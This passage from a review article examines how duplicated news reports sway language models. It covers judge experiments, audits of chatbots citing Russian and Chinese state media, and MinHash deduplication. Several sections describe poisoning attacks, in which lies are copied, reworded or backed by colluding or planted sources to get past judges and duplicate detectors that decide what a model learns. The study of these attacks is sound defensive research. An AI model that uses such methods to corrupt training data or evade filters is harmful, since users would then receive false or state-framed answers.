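When a government source conflicted with an unnamed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while 72.5% of the original preference for the government remained. The student model had trained only on examples whose sources were newspapers and private persons, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. However, the final test also included a prompt about credibility, so training alone may not account for all of the reduction. Schuster and colleagues point out that in such a simple setting, deleting the duplicate table would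 have worked too.

### Three reprints of one report

Metales and colleagues tested four models as judges, which decide whether a claim is true, using prompts with no conflicting reports. A typical prompt listed three invented outlets, each with the sentence "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and asked whether the claim was true. Ta Tasken doesn't exist, so the judges could rely only on the reports. The judges were Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Microsoft's phi4 with 14 billion, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

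The table gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
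| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

For Llama 3.2 and phi4, three copies turned most rejections into acceptances. Acceptance rose less for the Gemini models, and their increases were not statistically significant. Flash's acceptance rate had little room to rise because it accepted nearly everything after one report.

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how much evidence a judge requires, not how well it tells true claims from false ones. Forcing judges to choose between true and false doesn't explain the effect of copies. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 68% of claims with one report but only 4% with three copies.

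Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. To test whether longer prompts were confusing these small models, Metales and colleagues also placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate fell to 40%, which suggests that length explains much of its drop, but phi4's stayed at 93%. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections. Without them, its rate at ten copies was 61%, still well below 90%. The study doesn't explain the rest of the drop. Since acceptance can fall as copies are added, the effect of 12 reprints can't be estimated by extrapolating from the results for one and three copies.

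Outlet names affected the two smaller judges. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, and phi4 accepted 62% instead of 90%. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama 3.2, like the other models, favoured a repeated table even when the same user supplied both copies. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since repetition can determine which of two equally plausible dates a model chooses without being enough to make it call an unsupported claim true.

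Attributing identical copies to well-known outlets (Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News) lowered phi4's acceptance to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that the same text from three rival newsrooms may look suspicious. The names did not have this effect when the reports were worded differently.

Rewording matters more for content farms. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings and 76% of those that appeared in three identical copies. Nothing indicated that anyone had gathered the information separately for each wording. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that *GroupQA*, a 2026 study of questions with several supporting documents, also found that paraphrased repetition can be more persuasive than distinct documents.

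Copies had less influence when a claim contradicted something the judge had already learned. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims about familiar facts from 7% to 24%, and of true updates to such facts from 5% to 20%. This is a problem for news because a report of a real change contradicts older information just as a false report does, so a judge that rejects false claims will often reject true updates too.

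### Notes about shared origins

Metales and colleagues also told the judges in a note that the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of the false claims when shown three copies and 20% when shown ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims with the note, but it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. It was stricter than it would have been if it had counted the copies as one report, since it accepted 64% of false claims after a single unlabelled report. The forced choice probably exaggerates this difference. When Pro could answer "Unsure", it accepted only 11% of claims after one report, and with the note it answered "Unsure" every time.

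A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any judge. But a note calling three differently worded copies rewrites of one story cut Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%. An incorrect note of this kind could therefore lead Pro to reject real news that several reporters had confirmed.

A table of origins sometimes worked better than a note. It listed each outlet beside the same wire-story number, with no instruction about how to count the outlets. With the table, acceptance was 42% for Llama 3.2, 49% for Flash and 1% for Pro, but was still 88% for phi4.

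### Newer models with labelled sources

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including some much newer ones, on scenarios in which messengers pass on records from original observers. Repeating one report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points. Adding a second messenger with the same record changed them by 5.7 points, and giving that messenger a separate record changed them by 58.7 points. The separate record changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3 points.

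These models did distinguish a new source from a repeat of an existing one when the prompt described where each report came from. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the test's design. In a second test, which also varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's response by only 0.7 points.

A model can also identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B could name the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records didn't change any of its choices. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* makes the same distinction for medical papers that report on the same clinical trial, and describes models that give those papers too much combined weight.

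Zhang and colleagues' conflicts had no correct answer, so their results can't show how much weight a shared source deserves. The answer depends on how closely the reports' errors are related. For measurements with normally distributed errors, a standard result makes k reports equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Twelve exact copies have ρ = 1 and are worth one report. If 12 reporters attended the same briefing but also made some checks of their own, ρ might be 0.5, and their reports would be worth about 1.8. Counting them as one would discard real evidence.

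In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test that uses true-or-false reports and has exact answers. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave these numbers and the degree of dependence between reports from one source. If a statement starts at even odds, one report supporting it makes it 65% likely. Three independent reports that agree raise this to 86%, but three copies of one report leave it at 65%.

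The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports, and the weight that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Dependence between reports | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (same content) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three reports with the same content almost as three independent ones. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse, giving the three reports weights of 3.4 and 5.5 respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. They were the only models run with a reasoning mode on, so the test can't separate the benefit of a stronger model from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

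Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only each source's earliest report. When the reports shared all their content, this instruction lowered Haiku's average squared error by 0.030. But it can also make a good model less accurate. When the reports were independent, it raised the error of Opus and Sol by 0.044 because they followed it and ignored useful evidence.

News articles seldom carry such precise labels. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of stating it exactly. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Both still gave less weight to more dependent reports. Neither model had to identify copies from the articles themselves, which is much harder when reprints omit the credit line.

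### What a prompt test can't show about pretraining

A model can compare copies that appear together in a prompt before it answers. During pretraining, however, copies of the bridge story are usually scattered across the corpus, and the loss has no term for whether the same text appeared earlier under another newspaper's name.

A model could therefore weigh labelled copies in a prompt perfectly and still have learned the budget explanation from 12 reprints. Conversely, Llama 3.2 accepted many more claims after three copies in a prompt, but three copies in pretraining might not change its answers. In the *Hubble* experiments, one to four copies in pretraining usually had only a slight effect.

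Most of the tests that found strong copying effects also used small or old models. The tests of Llama 3.2 and phi4 used compressed versions, and the newest models that Schuster and colleagues tested date from 2025. The results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that current leading models don't necessarily show the same effects, at least when the prompt identifies the sources.

The two routes might still reinforce each other. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave 12 models suggested answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science. A suggestion had more influence if the model already gave that answer a high probability. If news works the same way, reprints in the training data could make the budget explanation more probable, which would make a later search result with the same explanation more persuasive. Kawada and Kellis didn't test news or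 vary the training data, so this is a guess.

### A judge that selects what another model learns

Metales and colleagues connected the two routes more directly. They simulated 30 days of reports and had a judge decide which claims a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, should learn. The set-up came from *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), an earlier study of learners that keep the inputs they predict worst. Lies about familiar facts are improbable by definition, so such a learner absorbed nearly all of them. A learner that picked claims at random absorbed a similar share.

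Each new simulation contained 500 true claims and 171 lies. In the copying attack, every lie appeared in one original report and ten verbatim copies. Half the true claims came from a single source, and the other half came from two or three independent sources. Metales and colleagues took the number of copies of each true report from their CC-News count.

Simple counting rules failed in this stream. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths. A rule that required two separate copy chains accepted half the truths and 57% of the copied lies. The simulated detector caught 92% of copies, and a single missed copy looked like a second source. The chance that it missed at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

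Letting the judge see only the earliest report from each detected chain worked better.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

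Removing copies lowered the share of copied lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths by no more than 4.2. Flash improved least because it already accepted most claims after one report, and removing copies couldn't change that.

The judge reconsidered a claim each time its evidence changed, and the claim passed if the judge approved it once. A lie with ten copies therefore had several chances to pass. This also makes the judges' lower acceptance at ten copies less reassuring, because in the stream a lie could already have passed when the third copy arrived.

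Metales and colleagues compared a student that learned every report with one that learned each claim only from its first report. The first absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people and the second 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. In this system, most of the harm from copying arose when the judge selected claims, and little came from training on more copies of claims it had already accepted.

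That result may not carry over to pretraining. The student kept a store of accepted claims and trained on a sample of them again with each new batch, so it could see a claim repeatedly after accepting it once. An ordinary pretraining run has no such store, and by the end the model may have forgotten a report that appeared only once. Both students also absorbed most of the lies, so extra copies could have little effect.

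### Claims inserted into real articles

The simulation drew each detector error at random. Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into real CC-News articles and ran their detectors on the text. They also added a detector that compares names in two reports, to catch rewrites. The table gives the share of lies that the judge accepted.

| Copies of each lie | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
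|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

For phi4, the share of copied lies accepted fell to 9%, compared with 33% in the simulation. One reason is that a report could join a chain by matching any earlier copy in it, not only the original. The detector's misses on rewrites were also concentrated in a few groups of articles, whereas in the simulation they were spread evenly, which gave many lies at least one copy that looked independent.

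The result for reprints is partly circular, however. Metales and colleagues took the reprints from chains that the same text detector had found in their earlier count, so the detector was almost certain to find them again. Together, the two detectors linked 5,126 of 5,130 copies. The rewrites don't have this problem, because phi4 wrote them without reference to either detector. But the study had only 20 groups of rewritten articles, which it reused for many different lies.

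Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. Both models received only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, so the experiment doesn't show how they would assess a full article with quotations, context and caveats.

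### Sources that coordinate without copying

Colluding sources agree on a false claim but write their own reports. In the simulation, two such sources backed each lie. Copy removal had no effect because there were no copies, and phi4 accepted 60% of the lies either way. A rule that required two chains admitted all of them. On real articles, the same rule admitted 99%.

An honest mistake can produce the same pattern, for example when two reporters rely on the same misinformed council official. To catch the error, a judge would need to know whom each reporter interviewed.

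Checking claims against trusted sources can also fail if an attacker can plant material there. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich checked claims that contradicted the model's knowledge against such sources. This recovered real updates and admitted no lies as long as the attacker couldn't plant anything. When the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, those lies passed, and the system did worse than the judge alone.

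## Audits of released models and chatbots

When a chatbot repeats a widely copied claim, researchers often can't tell from the answer whether the claim came from training or from a web search. They test models without a search tool to study what the weights contain. Audits of chatbots that search the web mostly measure retrieval. A developer can change those results quickly by blocking a site, but removing a claim from the weights is much harder.

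### State media in a model's memory

Much of the public concern is about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the operators are publishing for crawlers and search engines, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

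*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that Common Crawl contained 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each Common Crawl release, and developers filter those pages before training.

DFRLab also tested memorization in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a text and checked whether the model produced the rest.

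| Text | In Common Crawl | Model's completion |
|---|---|---|
| One RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Archived, number not given | Nearly word for word |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Pages archived without their text | Nothing reproduced |

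The Glassbridge result arose because those pages load their articles with a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages.

The contrast between the RT article and Reliable Russian News is weak evidence that repeated captures cause memorization. Meta removes duplicates before training, so the 17 captures may have become one document. The model might have learned the article from copies on other sites, which DFRLab didn't count. Meta's filters may have removed Reliable Russian News altogether, or the model may have trained on its pages without memorizing them. A better test would take many articles from the same outlet and compare recall between those with few copies and those with many.

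The experiment also doesn't test the Pravda network itself. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, and almost a year later Common Crawl still held only 37 of the network's English pages. DFRLab nevertheless expects the 40,000 pages to skew later models. It cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but those documents taught a trigger phrase that no other text contradicted. Researchers could test the network's effect directly on a large base model trained on web pages from 2025.

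### Scripted news in Chinese training data

Chinese newspapers are a clearer case of many outlets carrying the same text, because the government sends them scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for text that overlapped with these articles in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus made from Common Crawl.

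They counted a match when the cosine similarity of the two texts' five-word runs was at least 0.2. If the texts have a and b runs, s of them shared, and neither text repeats a run, this similarity is

s / √(ab)

Two texts with 400 runs each reach 0.2 when they share 80 runs, which is a Jaccard similarity of only 0.11. This is much looser than the threshold of 0.6 that Metales and colleagues used for news copies, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Most pairs that meet the looser threshold still contain real copying. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant judged that 85.6% shared copied text, and another judged that 94.8% did.

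About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. When Waight and colleagues ran the same search with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of CulturaX matched.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on a known government or news site, although the list of such sites was probably incomplete. Some of the ten sites with the most matches had no obvious connection to state media, including those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. A developer who excluded all the known government and news sites would therefore have kept nearly nine in ten of the matching documents.

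Few of the matches were complete reprints. Usually only a section overlapped, often on a page that combined several pieces of content, which may be why deduplication didn't remove these pages. Some of the overlap is official phrasing that many writers use, and Waight and colleagues think the spread of this phrasing explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread and can't be read as a count of republished reports.

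To test whether commercial models had trained on the state articles, researchers selected 1,000 phrases typical of those articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, each 20 words long. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and at least as large a share of these as of the other phrases.

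This test is more lenient than the verbatim recall test because it accepts a continuation that differs from the original in up to 40% of its characters. For example, one passage describes countries that want to develop while keeping their independence, and a model's answer counted as memorized even though it said they wanted to keep their unique culture. Waight and colleagues also chose phrases that were common and distinctive, so the percentages don't show how much of the state articles the models had memorized.

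Several of the memorized phrases from ordinary web text are notices that Chinese portals attach to reprinted articles. In one, the site states that it is publishing the article to spread information and doesn't necessarily endorse it. The wording of the notice is the same each time, though the articles may differ.

### From scripted news to favourable answers

A model could memorize official phrases without giving more favourable answers about the government. Waight and colleagues tested whether this was the case by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles resembled the scripted ones in topic, year and length. After each round of training, they used English instructions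 to turn the model into a chatbot, asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted news or web pages also raised the rate, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

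The experiment by Waight and colleagues is the closest evidence on framing, because the scripted and unscripted articles covered similar subjects and differed mainly in who wrote them. It also shows that a slant can survive instruction tuning, which removed most of the effect of planted company claims in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. The slant may have survived because the model was trained on the scripted articles just before tuning, and because the tuning was in English. Waight and colleagues warn that this training order probably exaggerates the effect. They also didn't vary the number of copies of each article, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of repetition.

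Researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese-language training data carry the state's framing, the Chinese answers should be more favourable. They translated each pair of answers into one language, then asked nine research assistants which was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer GPT-3.5 had originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

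When language models judged the answers, larger models showed bigger differences. The Chinese answer was more favourable for 68.8% of questions with Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% with the larger Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The same comparison in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers, gave a similar result. The less free a country's press, the more questions in its language tended to produce answers favourable to those in power. The researchers report the same pattern across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, a much newer model, in an article for the politics site Good Authority.

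These comparisons can't isolate the effect of copied state media. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and even ordinary Chinese web pages shifted Llama 2's answers. Censorship also removes competing reports. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, makes this point about Russian web text, where the law suppresses alternatives to the state's position on some topics. In the bridge example, 12 of the 14 documents use the agency's framing, and deleting the other two would raise that framing's share to 100% without any more copying.

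### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known figure about the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 test of ten chatbots, most of which could search the web. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (about 33%) repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither.

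NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI systems. However, only 56 of the answers linked to Pravda articles, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim therefore did not link to a Pravda article. Since Pravda sites republish other people's material, the chatbots could have found the same claims in the original sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support the claim.

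Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, five repeated obscure details from Pravda articles, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 of the Pravda links, and the prompts with obscure details produced 20. The prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none in 96 answers. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links in all three groups.

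That argument is weaker than it looks, because a network that republishes everything would be most visible where nobody else has written about the subject, even if its operators were trying to influence chatbots on every subject. The results suggest that ample reliable coverage keeps Pravda out of the answers, but the evidence is thin, since it covers only three well-known falsehoods. An article in Lawfare combines the two explanations, arguing that repetition across fringe sites is one way to exploit a gap in coverage.

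In such a gap, the number of copies may matter less than it does for the bridge story. If nobody else has covered a claim, one article makes up 100% of the coverage whether it appears once or 12 times. Extra copies could still make the claim easier for a search engine to find, or lead a model that counts each site as a separate source to treat the claim as confirmed. Neither audit varied the number of copies, so neither could measure these effects.

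### Russian-language answers about an election

*LLM grooming, measured* is a much larger audit by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. They collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election, and counted how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

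| Language of the answer | Answers citing such a source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the answers rarely identified as state-affiliated. The rate didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election had a rate of 20.9%, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the language and isn't specific to Latvia.

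Gaps in coverage don't explain this pattern well, because the state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Some of those topics may have had plenty of coverage in Latvian but little independent coverage in Russian. The audit also measured something different from the two Pravda audits. An answer can cite the state news agency TASS and still be accurate, and most of the answers in the Latvian audit were factual.

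### How questions and scoring change the rates

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates news sites. The audit asked only about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

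One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, a claim GDI considers false. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to presenting the capture as fact. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. The prompt had not pointed out that these reports shared a source.

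A scorer who counts any repetition as a failure would fail Claude's answer. The table shows how the rate, calculated from GDI's percentages for the same answers, changes under stricter definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim at all | 70% | 71% |
| Repeating it without casting doubt on it or contradicting it | 28% | 57% |
| Presenting it as true | 20% | 34% |

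The models look equally unreliable in the top row, but Mistral's rate is twice Claude's in the middle row. NewsGuard's rule falls between the first two definitions because it counts a claim repeated with a warning as misinformation, but not a claim that the answer then refutes. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, which explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. They also tested fewer chatbots and used different prompts.

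Counting links can also be misleading. GDI's researchers found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so they had to read the answers to see which sources it had used.

Changes in how often chatbots refuse to answer can distort comparisons over time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard figures for false claims about the news in general. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining responses refuted the claim, the share of correct refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%. This 9-point rise is about half the 17-point rise across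 all questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that chatbots had also gained access to the web, which made some answers more accurate and others worse.

The choice of questions can matter more than the scoring. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of answers about gaps in coverage and 2% of other answers. An audit made up entirely of gap questions would report a rate of 70%, while one in which a tenth of the questions were about gaps would report about 9%. None of these audits shows how often ordinary users ask about such gaps, so their rates are not estimates of how often people receive false answers.

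The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. In a study published in October 2025, ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and such citations were more likely when the question was biased in Russia's favour.

Smaller tests can sound more alarming because they count chatbots instead of answers. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions each, all containing propaganda messages, and found references to Russian-funded or Kremlin-aligned sites in the answers of four of them. With so few chatbots and questions, a single citation could change the result from three in five to four in five.

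### Which copy a chatbot cites

A citation shows which page a chatbot used, but the text may have first appeared elsewhere. A link to a Pravda site usually leads to material republished from a Russian state outlet, an official or an influencer, so an audit that records only the site's name misses the original source. In the bridge example, an answer could cite three newspapers and appear to have three sources when all of them had printed the agency's report.

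Blocking one copy doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot from using another. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Counting only citations to Pravda domains would have shown an improvement, even though Copilot was still using the network's material.

The same problem affects ordinary news. To find out whether a chatbot favours originals or reprints, an auditor would have to compare the text of each cited page with other outlets' versions and work out which was published first. The auditor would also need to know which versions the chatbot could reach, because if the original is behind a paywall or its publisher blocks AI crawlers, a syndicated copy may be the only version available to cite.

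## Trials of duplicate removal

Blocking one website leaves a story's copies on other sites in place, whereas removing duplicates before training can target every copy a detector finds. Developers of large web corpora already do this routinely. Researchers have judged the results mainly by how much training text a model reproduces and how well it scores on general benchmarks. They haven't tested whether deduplication changes which account of a news event a model learns, so any effect on framing can only be inferred from which copies the detectors keep.

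### How hashing finds near-duplicates

MinHash, which Metales and colleagues used for their count, gives each document a list of numbers, and two documents agree at any one position with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, s. With billions of documents, comparing every pair of lists would take far too long, so developers add a step called locality-sensitive hashing:

1. They split each list into r groups of b numbers.
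2. They sort the documents by the contents of each group, which brings documents with an identical group together.
3. They treat two documents as duplicates if at least one whole group matches.

All b numbers in a group match with probability s^b, so the group fails to match with probability 1 − s^b. A pair escapes only if all r groups fail. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − s^b)^r

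*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 groups of eight. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* used 450 groups of 20, then checked each match with a second comparison. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* used 40 groups of 20, and compared runs of five characters instead of five words. The table gives the chance of catching a pair under each setting.

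| Similarity of the pair | 14 groups of 8 | 450 groups of 20 | 40 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 12% |
| 0.81 | 94% | over 99% | 45% |
| 0.90 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

(The Japanese paper gives 92.5% for a similarity of 0.9, which is the formula's result for 20 groups, not 40.)

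Two corpora can both be "deduplicated with MinHash" and still contain very different numbers of reprints. The bridge story cut to 280 words has a similarity of 0.70 to the original, so FineWeb's settings would miss it 44% of the time. More full copies in the corpus wouldn't help, because identical texts produce identical MinHash values and the short reprint would match all of them or none. A reprint cut at a different point could still link the short reprint to the full copies, because FineWeb's makers joined matching pairs into clusters.

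### The effect on memorized text

Trials of duplicate removal began with *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. In 2021, Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed, and one with repeated strings of at least 50 tokens cut wherever they occurred in a document. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt.

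In the original model's output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a 50-token string copied exactly from the training data. The share fell to 0.19% for a model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for one trained without repeated strings. Both models predicted new text about as well as the original or better, with less training data.

Removing near-duplicates took out only 3% of C4's documents, so a small part of the corpus accounted for most of the copying. That part may not have been news. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times, and the largest cluster of near-duplicates had more than 250,000 documents. Lee and colleagues didn't break the results down by number of copies, so the tenfold drop can't be applied to a story with 11 reprints.

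They did find that news was unusually repetitive. In RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles from Common Crawl, 13.6% of articles were near-duplicates. Its makers had already tried to remove copies by comparing the first 100 characters of each article, but a different dateline alone can make that check miss a copy. In another news dataset, two sentences were identical except that one began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

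Cutting repeated strings can remove an agency paragraph inside a longer local article, which comparing whole documents would miss. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports small trials in which this method led to better benchmark scores than MinHash alone, and adding MinHash to it brought no significant gain. Lee and colleagues warn that cutting repeated strings could also remove credit lines, which are often repeated across documents, so a model could learn the content without its attribution. They didn't study this or any other drawback of deduplication.

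### One snapshot or all of them

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would give better models. They started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, and removed near-duplicates across all of them, working from the newest snapshot to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a sample of those tokens scored only slightly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

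They then looked at a 2013 snapshot from which the process had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on what remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. The pages that remained had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

They attribute most of the benefit to removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents, and say that removing small clusters can do harm. Suppose the crawler captures one good page in 50 snapshots and 50 junk pages once each. If a developer removes duplicates only within each snapshot, the good page accounts for 50 of 100 documents. If the developer removes them across all snapshots, it accounts for one of 51, so the junk grows from half of the documents to nearly all of them.

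Removing duplicates separately within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better scores. Penedo and colleagues also tried milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, but all of them lowered the scores.

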